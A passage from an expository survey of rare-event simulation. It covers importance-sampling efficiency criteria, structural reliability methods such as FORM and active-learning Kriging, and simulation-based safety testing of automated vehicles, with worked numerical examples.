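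With 10,000 draws, the true relative error is 1%. In 99 cases out of 100, however, the large value does not appear, so all the draws are equal, the sample variance is zero and the estimate is 0.1% too low. In the remaining cases, the estimate is about 10% too high. The sample variance is erratic because its own variance depends on the fourth moment of $Y$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y^4]/p^4$ is about $1/p$ here.

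L'Ecuyer and colleagues define a relative moment of order $k$ as bounded if $\mathbb{E}[Y^k]/p^k$ stays below a fixed number. Order 2 is bounded relative error, and each order implies the lower ones. If the standard deviation of $Y$ stays in proportion to $p$, order 4 also keeps the relative error of the sample variance bounded. The related criterion of bounded normal approximation requires $\mathbb{E}|Y-p|^3$ divided by the cube of the standard deviation to stay bounded. As the sample grows, the actual coverage of a 95% confidence interval then approaches 95% at a speed that does not depend on how rare the event is.

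Even vanishing relative error does not imply these stronger properties. L'Ecuyer and colleagues construct a small repairable machine whose failure probability is about $\varepsilon^6$ for small $\varepsilon$. One unusual route to failure has a weight $\varepsilon^{-4}$ times as large as $p$, and the proposal samples it with probability $\varepsilon^{12}$. Its contribution to $m$ is $\varepsilon^{12} \times \varepsilon^{-8} = \varepsilon^4$, which vanishes, but its contribution to the relative fourth moment is $\varepsilon^{-4}$, which grows without limit. Raising the proposal's probability for that route to $\varepsilon^8$ keeps its contribution bounded for relative moments of every order.

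For the one-sided normal tail, the error bars are more reliable than the criteria suggest. The relative fourth moment grows like $3.9\,c^3$, so the criterion fails at order 4, but at $c = 5$ the sample variance from 570 draws is typically within 14% of the true variance.

### Is the variance too strict a standard?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, object that a small variance is sufficient for an accurate estimate but not necessary. The link between the two is Chebyshev's inequality:

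$$P\left(|\hat p - p| > \delta p\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n\,\delta^2 p^2}$$

The right-hand side can be huge while the left-hand side is tiny. In one of their examples, the second failure mode lies twice as far out as the first. The aircraft would then fail above 5 or below −10, with the proposal centred on 5. The relative variance is $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, far worse than crude Monte Carlo's. But gusts below −10 account for less than $10^{-16}$ of the failure probability, and the proposal produces one with probability $4 \times 10^{-51}$. No simulation will ever contain such a draw, and the estimate is accurate without it.

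Their alternative, probabilistic efficiency, uses the error directly instead of the variance. For a tolerance such as 5%, let $\delta$ be the smallest number such that the estimate lies within $\delta p$ of the true probability $p$ in at least 95% of simulations. The estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every tolerance, $\delta$ goes to zero as $p \to 0$ while $n$ grows more slowly than any power of $1/p$. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if $\delta$ only stays below some constant less than 1.

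Bai and colleagues prove the strong version by splitting the failures into a main part with probability $p_1$ and a remainder with probability $p_2$. The proposal has to be logarithmically efficient for the main part, and both $p_2/p$ and the chance that any of the $n$ draws lands in the remainder have to go to zero. So a tilt towards the most probable dominating point is enough when the others are exponentially less probable. If several points are equally the most probable, a mixture of tilts towards them is enough.

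This matters when there are many dominating points. Bai and colleagues added random noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network misread it. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and there may be many more. Estimates using one point and 41 points did not differ noticeably, and both agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever it could produce an estimate. Using more points also widened the confidence intervals.

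A second experiment supports the theory less directly. The task was to estimate the chance that a ten-step random walk crosses a threshold, a problem with ten dominating points. In the rarest case, a proposal using only the first point gave $9.15 \times 10^{-8}$, and one using all ten gave $9.23 \times 10^{-8}$. Bai and colleagues put the probability of the first point's region at only $7.9 \times 10^{-8}$, about 85% of the total. The one-point proposal must therefore have reached many of the other failures too, presumably because they lie close by. A one-point proposal cannot rely on this when failure modes lie far apart, such as gusts from opposite sides.

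The weak version is also very permissive. In the two-sided gust problem, the proposal that misses the left side has a $\delta$ of about 0.5, so its estimator qualifies. An estimator that always captures only 1% of the failure probability would also qualify. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the older ones, for problems in which nobody can find all the dominating points. They call the older criteria safer when all the points can be found. Their confidence intervals hold only if the neglected failures are negligible and the sample is too small to reach them.

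### Too few draws from an imperfect proposal

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study the estimates a poorly chosen proposal gives when the sample is too small. They let the sample size grow as a power of $1/p$. If the proposal tilts too little, the run contains no failures. If it tilts too far, the run contains plenty of failures, but the estimate converges to the probability of a smaller event inside the failure event. This smaller event expands as the sample grows, so the estimate starts too low and climbs towards $p$.

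The one-sided gust problem shows how severe this can be. Suppose the analyst centres the proposal on 10 when failure starts at 5. Almost every draw is then a failure, but few draws land just above 5, where most real failures lie. In a run of 1,000 draws, the weakest gust is typically about 6.8, and the estimate is near $2 \times 10^{-11}$, more than 10,000 times too low. With 100,000 draws it is still about ten times too low, and it takes around a million to get the right order of magnitude.

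Choi and Glynn also measure how accuracy improves with the computing budget, which they call logarithmic relative accuracy. For the aircraft that withstands gusts from the left up to 6, the error of the proposal centred on 5 falls at the usual rate until about half a million draws, then levels off at 0.3%, the share of failures that the proposal misses. Crude Monte Carlo needs about $3 \times 10^{11}$ draws to reach the same accuracy, and is the better method only with more draws than that. A comparison of variances would favour crude Monte Carlo at every sample size, even though the proposal reaches an error of 1% with far fewer draws.

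### Checking a finished run

Because of apparent bias, an unbiased estimate can be far too low in nearly every simulation, but it can't be far too high in most of them. Since the estimate is never negative and averages $p$, the chance that it exceeds $20p$ is at most 1 in 20 (otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $p$). So with 95% confidence, the failure probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This holds for importance sampling with a fixed proposal and for unbiased splitting, no matter how badly the proposal or score is chosen. There is no matching upper bound, so a surprisingly low estimate is much more suspect than a surprisingly high one.

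**Effective sample size** detects a proposal that tilts too far. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the chi-square divergence, which for a rare event equals the relative variance $m-1$, so the effective sample size estimates $n/m$. The 1,000 draws centred on 10 would have an effective size of around 2. The check would also have flagged Tuffin's estimate of $1.8 \times 10^{-40}$. Its sample variance, $3.2 \times 10^{-74}$, is about a million times the square of the estimate, as would happen if one run in a million supplied nearly the whole total. The check is useless for a missed failure mode, and Chatterjee and Diaconis doubt any diagnostic that depends on an accurate importance sampling estimate.

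**Independent repetitions** should each include the search for the proposal or the levels, since much of the variation may come from that search. They also give a reliable error bar for subset simulation, whose samples are correlated. If one repetition in ten comes out far higher than the rest, the analyst should keep it in the average, because it may be the only one that found an important failure mode. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because all the repetitions may have missed the same mode. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten misses are compatible with a 26% chance of finding the mode each time. Comparing estimates at increasing sample sizes also helps. An estimate that keeps climbing has not converged, but one that has stopped climbing may start again with more samples.

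A second method is most informative when the two methods fail for different reasons, as splitting and importance sampling often do. But if both use the same score function, they may miss the same failures. If two unbiased estimates differ by a large factor, the higher one is more likely to be near the truth.

Many analysts instead check their estimate against crude Monte Carlo at a milder threshold, where crude Monte Carlo needs far fewer samples. This tests the code and the weights, but the dominant failure mode can change between the two thresholds. Suppose a sudden sensor fault also brings the aircraft down, with probability $10^{-6}$, whatever the wind. At a gust threshold of 3, the fault causes less than 0.1% of failures, so an estimate that ignores it passes the comparison. At a threshold of 5, the fault causes 78% of failures.

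If none of the runs entered a failure mode, no calculation on their output can rule that mode out, because a simulator without it would have given the same output. An assumption such as monotonicity can exclude the mode, but runs from the base distribution can only bound its probability. If a million of these runs produce no failures, the bound is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is ten times the probability of a gust above 5.

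## What do computed failure probabilities mean in structural engineering?

The checks described so far compare one simulated estimate with another. Structural engineers can also compare their estimates with real failures, because millions of buildings and bridges are in use and a few collapse each year. Their calculations start from a limit state function, which in the simplest case subtracts the load on a structure from its capacity:

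$$g = R - S$$

For a beam, $R$ is the load it can carry and $S$ is the load it has to carry. The beam fails when $g$ is zero or less. The inputs with $g = 0$ form the limit state surface, which separates safe inputs from failing ones. For larger structures, $g$ usually comes from a finite-element model, a program that divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they deform together.

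Suppose the capacity and the load are independent and normally distributed. The capacity has a mean of 350 kilonewtons (kN) and a standard deviation of 30 kN, and the load has a mean of 150 kN and a standard deviation of 40 kN. The margin $g$, which is capacity minus load, then has a mean of 200 kN and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50$ kN. Its mean is four standard deviations above zero, so the failure probability is $\Phi(-4) = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This result depends on the assumption that both distributions are normal, and a load with a heavier upper tail would give a higher failure probability.

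Engineers usually report the reliability index instead of the failure probability $p$. Its general definition is $\beta = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An index of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ and an index of 5 to $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Small differences in the index matter, since lowering it from 4 to 3.8 more than doubles the failure probability, from $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

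### The first-order reliability method

Most structures have more than two random inputs and no simple formula for $g$. The first-order reliability method, or FORM, approximates the failure probability without sampling:

1. Transform the random inputs into independent standard normal variables.
2. Use an optimiser to find the design point, the point on the limit state surface closest to the origin. This is the most probable failure in the transformed inputs.
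3. Replace the surface with a flat boundary that touches it at the design point. The distance from the origin to that point is the index $\beta$, and the failure probability is approximately $\Phi(-\beta)$.

For the beam, the transformed limit state function is $g = 200 + 30u_R - 40u_S$. The design point is $u_R = -2.4$ and $u_S = 3.2$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 3.2^2} = 4$ from the origin. At this point, the capacity and the load are both 278 kN, so the most probable failure combines a weak beam with a heavy load. FORM is exact here because the boundary is flat.

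A curved boundary causes errors in FORM, which can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a structure fails when $u_1$ exceeds 4 minus 0.05 times the sum of the squares of its other inputs. The design point is at distance 4 however many other inputs there are, so FORM always gives $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With one other input, the true failure probability is about 30% higher. With 20, the sum of squares averages 20, so the boundary is typically at $u_1 = 3$ instead of 4, and the true probability is more than 40 times the FORM value.

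FORM can be noticeably wrong even for a structure with one design point. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) includes a truss, a framework of bars, that fails when it sags by more than 12 cm at midspan. FORM searches from 20 starting points all ended at the same design point, with a reliability index of 3.172. This index gives a failure probability of $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about half the reference value of $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$.

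FORM can also miss failure modes. The four-branch function, a standard test problem, has two inputs and four failure modes. In one version, the boundaries of all four modes come within a distance of 3 of the origin. FORM finds one of these modes and gives a failure probability of $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, while a billion crude Monte Carlo runs gave $4.45 \times 10^{-3}$.

Sampling methods do not require a flat boundary, and some work with many inputs. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) found that methods that perform well with few inputs may become impractical with many, but that some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation remain usable. Schuëller and Pradlwarter's 2007 benchmark focused on this difficulty. According to *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2005), it used three problems with many random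 variables, covering both linear and non-linear structures.

### How sampling methods compare

*A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation* (dos Santos and Beck, 2014) compared crude Monte Carlo with four faster methods on six problems and gave detailed results for three. The table shows two of these, a formula with six random inputs and a finite-element model of a steel transmission tower with two random inputs. Their reference failure probabilities are $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, respectively. Enhanced sampling, which the earlier sections did not cover, counts failures at milder thresholds and extrapolates to the real one.

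| Method | Formula, 2,300 runs: actual error | Reported relative error | Tower, 14,800 runs: actual error | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | No estimate | – | +147% | 50% |
| Importance sampling | −29% | 5.5% | −0.5% | 1.0% |
| Enhanced sampling | +315% | 59% | +21% | 41% |
| Subset simulation | −5% | 47% | +79% | 20% |

Subset simulation's estimate for the formula was only 5% off, but this was partly luck, since its reported relative error was 47%. Two variants that generated their random numbers differently gave estimates that were 40% and 61% too low.

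The importance sampling result is more worrying, because its estimate for the formula is about seven reported standard errors too low. The same two variants were also too low, by 30% and 19%, and the gap persisted in runs of up to a million draws. dos Santos and Beck attribute the gap to the proposal distribution and consider it acceptable but "of some concern". Their usual proposal is the base distribution with its mean moved to the design point. One of the six inputs has a uniform distribution, and moving that distribution would leave part of the input's original range without any draws. That would violate the support condition and could explain why the estimate settles on a value that is too low.

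Importance sampling did very well on the tower, although the reference value comes mainly from longer importance sampling runs. FORM also came within 1% of that value, even though the model includes large deformations and yielding steel.

### Replacing the simulator with a fitted function

The tower model takes less than half a second per run, but a detailed finite-element model can take hours, which makes even a few thousand runs impractical. Many analysts therefore fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation $\hat g$ of $g$, to a small number of runs and evaluate it on millions of random inputs. A popular choice is Kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between the runs and gives a standard error $\hat\sigma$ for each prediction. The standard error is zero at inputs already run and typically grows with distance from them.

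This introduces a second kind of error. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) splits the total error into sampling error and a bias from inputs that the surrogate misclassifies as safe or failed. More draws from the surrogate reduce only the sampling error. If a surrogate for the beam predicts margins that are 10 kN too low near the failure boundary, the reliability index falls from 4 to 3.8 and the estimated failure probability more than doubles. The same error at the average margin of 200 kN would not change the estimate, because the surrogate would still classify the beam as safe.

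An analyst should therefore spend most of the expensive runs near the boundary, but its location is unknown at the start. Active learning finds it step by step:

1. Run the simulator on a few inputs spread evenly over their range, and fit the surrogate.
2. Estimate the failure probability by drawing a large sample and evaluating the surrogate on it.
3. For each input in the sample, calculate $U = |\hat g|/\hat\sigma$, the number of standard errors between the prediction and the failure boundary.
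4. Run the simulator on the input with the smallest $U$, add the result to the data, and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every $U$ exceeds 2 or the estimate stops changing.

A predicted margin of 5 kN with a standard error of 10 kN has $U = 0.5$ and a 31% chance of having the wrong sign. With the same standard error, a margin of 30 kN has $U = 3$ and a 0.13% chance, so the next run uses the first input. When every $U$ exceeds 2, each of these chances is below 2.3%, provided the surrogate's standard errors are right.

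Active learning can greatly reduce the number of model runs. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) tested a method that approximates the failure modes separately. On a version of the four-branch function with a failure probability of $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$, the method needed a median of 40 evaluations with Kriging and 27 with PC-Kriging, which adds a polynomial trend. An earlier method needed 61 runs, each of which evaluated all four modes. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 45,000 runs for a relative error of 10%.

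The largest comparison here is *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021). They tested 39 strategies, built from different combinations of surrogates, sampling methods, rules for choosing the next run and stopping rules, on 20 problems with 2 to 100 inputs. They repeated nearly every test 15 times. A strategy could add at most 100 runs plus ten per input to its initial set, or 200 runs for a problem with ten inputs. No strategy was best on every problem, but the best overall used PC-Kriging with subset simulation.

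For most problems, the median error in the reliability index was below 1%, but the resulting error in the failure probability can be much larger. If the correct index is 4, an estimate that is 1% too low makes the failure probability 18% too high. When ranking strategies by their number of runs, Moustapha and colleagues accepted errors of up to 5% in the index. For their rarest event, which has an index of 5.15, an estimate that is 5% too low makes the failure probability almost four times the correct value.

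The study also found that the surrogates were never the main cause when a method failed. One of the hardest problems had four separate failure regions and a probability of $7.8 \times 10^{-7}$. For this problem, importance sampling around a single design point gave a wrong answer even with the original function, and crude Monte Carlo with ten million draws was not accurate enough. Subset simulation can use far more samples on a surrogate than on the original model, and the study used 100,000 per level. However, only two of the 20 problems involved a finite-element model, and the others were mostly explicit formulas.

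Benchmarks with published formulas also let analysts adjust their methods to the problem. A team from the Dutch research organisation TNO organised the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019. In its *Introduction*, they object that earlier comparisons let participants explore the problems in this unrealistic way. They kept the limit state functions on their own servers, so participants could only submit inputs and receive outputs. Nine research groups took part in the challenge, which had 27 problems. Moustapha and colleagues report that their entry, based on the best strategy from their benchmark, was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of them.

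Active learning can still miss a failure mode. If all the runs so far show a smooth, safe trend, Kriging may extend that trend, with a small standard error, into an unexplored region where the structure fails. Every $U$ there then exceeds 2, so the method never runs the simulator there and its estimate is too low. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* calls such estimates unconservative. For certification, engineers would prefer an estimate that errs on the high side. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods for producing such estimates and suggests research to strengthen their guarantees.

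### Notional probabilities and real collapses

Even if the exact failure probability implied by a model were known, many engineers would call it notional, meaning that it is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how often buildings collapse. The commentary to ASCE 7, the American standard for design loads, gives target reliabilities for different classes of building. *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a help page from the structural software company ideCAD, describes these targets as notional values that represent the committee's intent and that neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated.

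The calculation leaves out human error, which is one reason for caution. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* attributes most structural failures to errors in planning, design, construction and use, and notes that probability-based design methods do not account for errors in design and construction. The usual calculation considers only an unlucky combination of high load and low strength in a correctly designed and built structure.

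Suppose that one beam in a thousand has a serious construction error that halves its average capacity to 175 kN and leaves the standard deviations unchanged. Such a beam has a reliability index of $25/50 = 0.5$ and fails with probability 31%. Across all beams, this adds $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to the failure probability, ten times the original $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Raising the design capacity from 350 to 370 kN lowers the computed probability nearly sixfold but lowers the total, including errors, by only about a quarter, which is less than better inspection would achieve.

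This suggests that buildings should collapse more often than calculations predict, but computed failure probabilities are on average higher than observed collapse frequencies. The comparison is rough because it mixes buildings from different periods and standards with different safety targets, and because several developing countries have high collapse frequencies. One possible explanation is that many structures are stronger than modelled, but engineers can rarely check this. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that they seldom know the actual stresses in a structure, and that its reserves of strength generally remain unknown because most structures never collapse.

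A computed failure probability can be too low because the model omits errors and too high because it omits reserves. Collapse statistics reflect only the combined effect, so even a close match with them would not validate the model.

Defenders of these calculations reply that a design code mainly needs to be consistent. A traditional safety factor might require the average capacity to be $350/150 = 2.33$ times the average load. This gives the beam in the example an index of 4 when the load's standard deviation is 40 kN, but an index of 6 when it is 15 kN, which makes the failure probability about 25,000 times lower. A committee can correct this inconsistency by calibration. It calculates the indices of designs that have proved satisfactory, chooses a target, and sets the code's safety factors so that new designs come close to it. With a target of 4, the beam with the steadier load needs an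 average capacity of only 284 kN.

The US standards institute NIST describes its publication on a probability-based load criterion for the American standard A58 as a major advance in how committees write structural codes. Calibrating a code does not require the probabilities to be correct in absolute terms, because a model that overstates every failure probability by the same factor still ranks designs in the same order.

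But the factor can differ between designs. The two beams now have the same index, but if one in a thousand beams of each design has an error that halves its average capacity, the beam with the steadier load is nearly twice as likely to fail as the other. Calibration has removed spare capacity that was unnecessary according to the calculation but protected against errors.

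## What have these methods shown about crashes of automated vehicles?

Before selling a new automated vehicle, its developers want to know how often it will crash. Structural engineers can compare their computed probabilities with decades of real collapses, but a new vehicle has no such record. Its developers could drive it in real traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take.

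### The mileage problem

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) uses the human rate of about 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse takes $3/(1.26 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 240 million miles without a fatal case. If the vehicle's true rate is 20% lower than the human rate, showing that it is lower takes far more driving. After 5.4 billion miles, the chance of showing this with the same confidence is still only about 50%.

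A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 22 million miles a year. It would need 11 years for the first test and about 245 years for the second. Kalra and Paddock similarly estimated that hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, would be required, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

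Larger fleets shorten the wait, and minor crashes are common enough to measure in far fewer miles. But developers update their software regularly, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Replacing the road with a simulation

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested an automated vehicle among five others on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, about 2 km long.

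The base distribution describes how those five vehicles behave. O'Kelly and colleagues learned it from public recordings of traffic on the same highway, using generative adversarial imitation learning. This method trains one neural network to drive and a second to distinguish that driving from the recorded driving, until the second can no longer do so reliably. They trained several driving networks and used the differences between them to model the variation between human drivers. Each run therefore draws a new driving style for the surrounding cars, along with new starting positions and speeds.

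The software under test receives simulated camera images or lidar (laser range) readings and returns driving commands. The analyst can treat it as a black box, without knowing how it works. This matters for systems built on large neural networks, which are too complicated for a formal proof of safety.

The score function is the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. A run's score is its lowest time to collision, and the run counts as a failure if that score is below a threshold.

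This definition affects what counts as a failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time from the centre of the tested car and stopped the run on impact. In a car 4.8 metres long, the centre is 2.4 metres from the obstacle when the front bumper touches it. A rear-end crash at a closing speed of 10 metres per second therefore has a score of 0.24 seconds, which is not a failure if the threshold is 0.14 seconds, so the study's failure probabilities are not crash probabilities. Sideswipes have lower scores because the centre is closer to the side of the car, and O'Kelly and colleagues found many of them among the most dangerous runs.

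### How much faster was the highway study?

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on more than 400 random inputs, most of them weights of the driving network. To keep the importance weights stable, they let the search shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01. Under the final proposal distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

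They report that the method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as crude Monte Carlo. The table shows their estimates and standard errors, in units of $10^{-5}$, for a test vehicle that relies mainly on lidar.

| Threshold (seconds) | Crude Monte Carlo, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Crude Monte Carlo, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
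| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

For the same number of final runs, cross-entropy is more precise than crude Monte Carlo at the two lowest thresholds and about as precise at the highest. But this comparison excludes the 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000, used to search for the proposal. If crude Monte Carlo had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 0.45, half that of cross-entropy. The search is worthwhile only if the analyst can reuse the proposal or find it with fewer runs. For a second test vehicle, which drives by camera and takes about 15 times as long to simulate, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough to find a proposal.

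For the second vehicle, with 50,000 final runs for each method, cross-entropy gave lower probabilities than crude Monte Carlo at all four thresholds tested. At 0.24 seconds, cross-entropy gave $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ and crude Monte Carlo gave $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Across both vehicles, seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are below the crude Monte Carlo figure. This could be chance, since estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs and are not independent, but a proposal distribution that misses some of the failures would produce the same pattern.

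O'Kelly and colleagues also claim a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing. They multiply the gain from cross-entropy by the speed of the simulator, which runs up to 30 times faster than real time. This assumes that a simulated hour is equivalent to an hour on the road, but the evidence for that concerns ordinary driving. Earlier researchers compared driving simulated by the imitation technique with the same kind of recordings and found realistic speeds, accelerations, lane changes and braking. Nobody compared the estimated probabilities with accident records, and O'Kelly and colleagues chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The recordings also contain only human drivers, so they cannot show how people react to an automated vehicle.

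### OpenPilot in sun and rain

Both vehicles in that study were research systems. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested a commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot, which assists a supervising driver on highways. At the time, more than 4,500 vehicles had driven a total of over 10 million miles with it. Norden and colleagues connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, again with five other vehicles. Runs lasted up to ten seconds, and the weather varied at random. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

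About one run in 10,000 failed. The cars travelled at roughly 20 metres per second, so a ten-second run covered an eighth of a mile, and the failure rate was about one per 1,250 miles. The reference value comes from 160,000 ordinary runs. Those runs would contain about 16 failures, which gives the reference value a relative error of about 25%.

Adaptive multilevel splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with crude Monte Carlo on the same number of runs. Under ideal conditions, the factor at this probability would be about 120, but here each replacement run needed several steps of a Markov chain. Crude Monte Carlo was better for failures more common than about one in a thousand.

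Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. Importance sampling produced about 1,000 times as many failures as crude Monte Carlo, and its estimate had about a hundredth of the variance. For this comparison, unlike in the earlier study, they gave crude Monte Carlo extra runs to match those used for splitting.

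The failures themselves may be more useful to an engineer than their rate. They fell into four groups by weather (sun or rain) and relative speed (low or high). In one run, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not account for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing the two components separately would have missed this failure, because each worked roughly as designed.

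The rate of one failure per 1,250 miles is hard to check against real driving. Over 10 million miles it would mean about 8,000 failures, and Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. But drivers supervise the real system and take over when necessary. In 2018 Comma AI claimed one such takeover per hour, or about one every 45 miles at the simulated speed, so drivers could have prevented nearly all of these failures. The simulation also left out the driver-attention monitor and the radar that most of the real cars used, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

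The only real-world figures Norden and colleagues found to compare with their rate were other manufacturers' reports of how often safety drivers took over. These ranged from once per 1,000 miles for Nuro to once per 11,000 miles for Waymo. They present the comparison with strong caveats because there is no accepted standard for when a safety driver should take over.

### Changing only the critical moments

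In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* a much larger gain from a method called dense reinforcement learning, which trains the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the training removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

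The trained vehicles depart from normal behaviour only at those moments, which keeps the importance weights from degenerating. Suppose a run has 1,000 time steps, and at one of them a neighbouring driver would cut in dangerously with probability 1 in 10,000. If the method raises this probability to 1 in 2, a run with the cut-in gets a weight of 0.0002. The other 999 steps follow the base distribution, so each multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

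Feng and colleagues report that their method evaluates a vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in naturalistic traffic, in which surrounding vehicles follow the base distribution throughout. Such testing is crude Monte Carlo, so we cannot tell from this speedup how the method compares with splitting or cross-entropy. We also cannot divide the 240 million miles of the mileage problem by 100,000 and conclude that 2,400 miles on the road would be enough, because the base distribution is itself a model.

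That model draws on real driving. CCAT, a centre that helped fund the work, says the data behind Mcity's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors record the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians. In part of the test, a real automated vehicle drove on a test track among virtual traffic, so the behaviour of the other road users still came from the simulation. Michigan Engineering (2023) shows one of these trials at Mcity, with a person in the driver's seat and a simulation running alongside.

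### Searching for the most likely crash

Many developers use falsification, which searches for any input that makes the vehicle crash. Norden and colleagues object that falsification tends to return exotic scenarios and gives engineers no way to decide which to fix first. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by searching for the most probable failure.

Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), describe how it works. A reinforcement learning program selects the disturbances at each time step, such as sensor errors or another driver's movements, and receives a reward:

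$$\text{reward} = \ln p(x_t) + \text{progress towards failure} + \text{bonus for reaching it}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance at step $t$ under the base distribution. Adding these logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the run's total density, so the program learns to find the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. Researchers have applied this method to collision avoidance in aircraft and to pedestrian avoidance in automated vehicles.

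In one of Lipkis and Agogino's examples, a drone fails if random disturbances make it lose 15 metres of height within five steps. Each disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 metre, so the most likely failure is a drop of 3 metres at every step. An engineer can replay this path to see what went wrong, but the path does not give the failure probability. To estimate that, Lipkis and Agogino start a Markov chain from the path and gradually connect the base distribution to the distribution of failures. Their estimate was $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, close to the exact value of $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and took about ten million runs. Crude Monte Carlo would need around 100 billion runs to produce one failure. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high on average, by about 0.7 of their standard error on a logarithmic scale.

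Their second example shows that the search can be useful even when it doesn't estimate a probability. A sign error in a drone's control software left two diagonal corridors in which the drone did not correct its position. Ten million ordinary runs produced no failures, but the search found the corridors in about 10,000 runs. The programmer should fix this error however rarely it causes a failure. A search result also depends less on the base distribution. If gusts are twice as strong as assumed, the failure probability may change by orders of magnitude, but the sign error is still there.

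Estimating the probability of failure becomes necessary when failures are unavoidable. No car can avoid every crash that other drivers cause, so a falsification tool will always find some, and its results cannot show whether a new software version is safer than the last. Researchers also disagree about how much access to the system a search for the most probable failure requires. Norden and colleagues say such methods need a detailed model of the system's inner workings, but in their first example Lipkis and Agogino control only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator.

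### Learned generators of crashes

A generative model can produce thousands of failures, while a search returns one or a few. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. Their model generates sequences of sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with one other vehicle at a crossroads. Training works like a cross-entropy search in which the elite runs are the 10% where the two vehicles came closest together.

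To judge the result, Wang and colleagues ran 770 million ordinary simulations, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. In the table, coverage is the share of crashes in these simulations that resemble at least one generated crash.

| Other vehicle comes from | Crash probability | Generated runs that crash: diffusion | Generated runs that crash: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
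|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | $7.57 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | $2.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | $9.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

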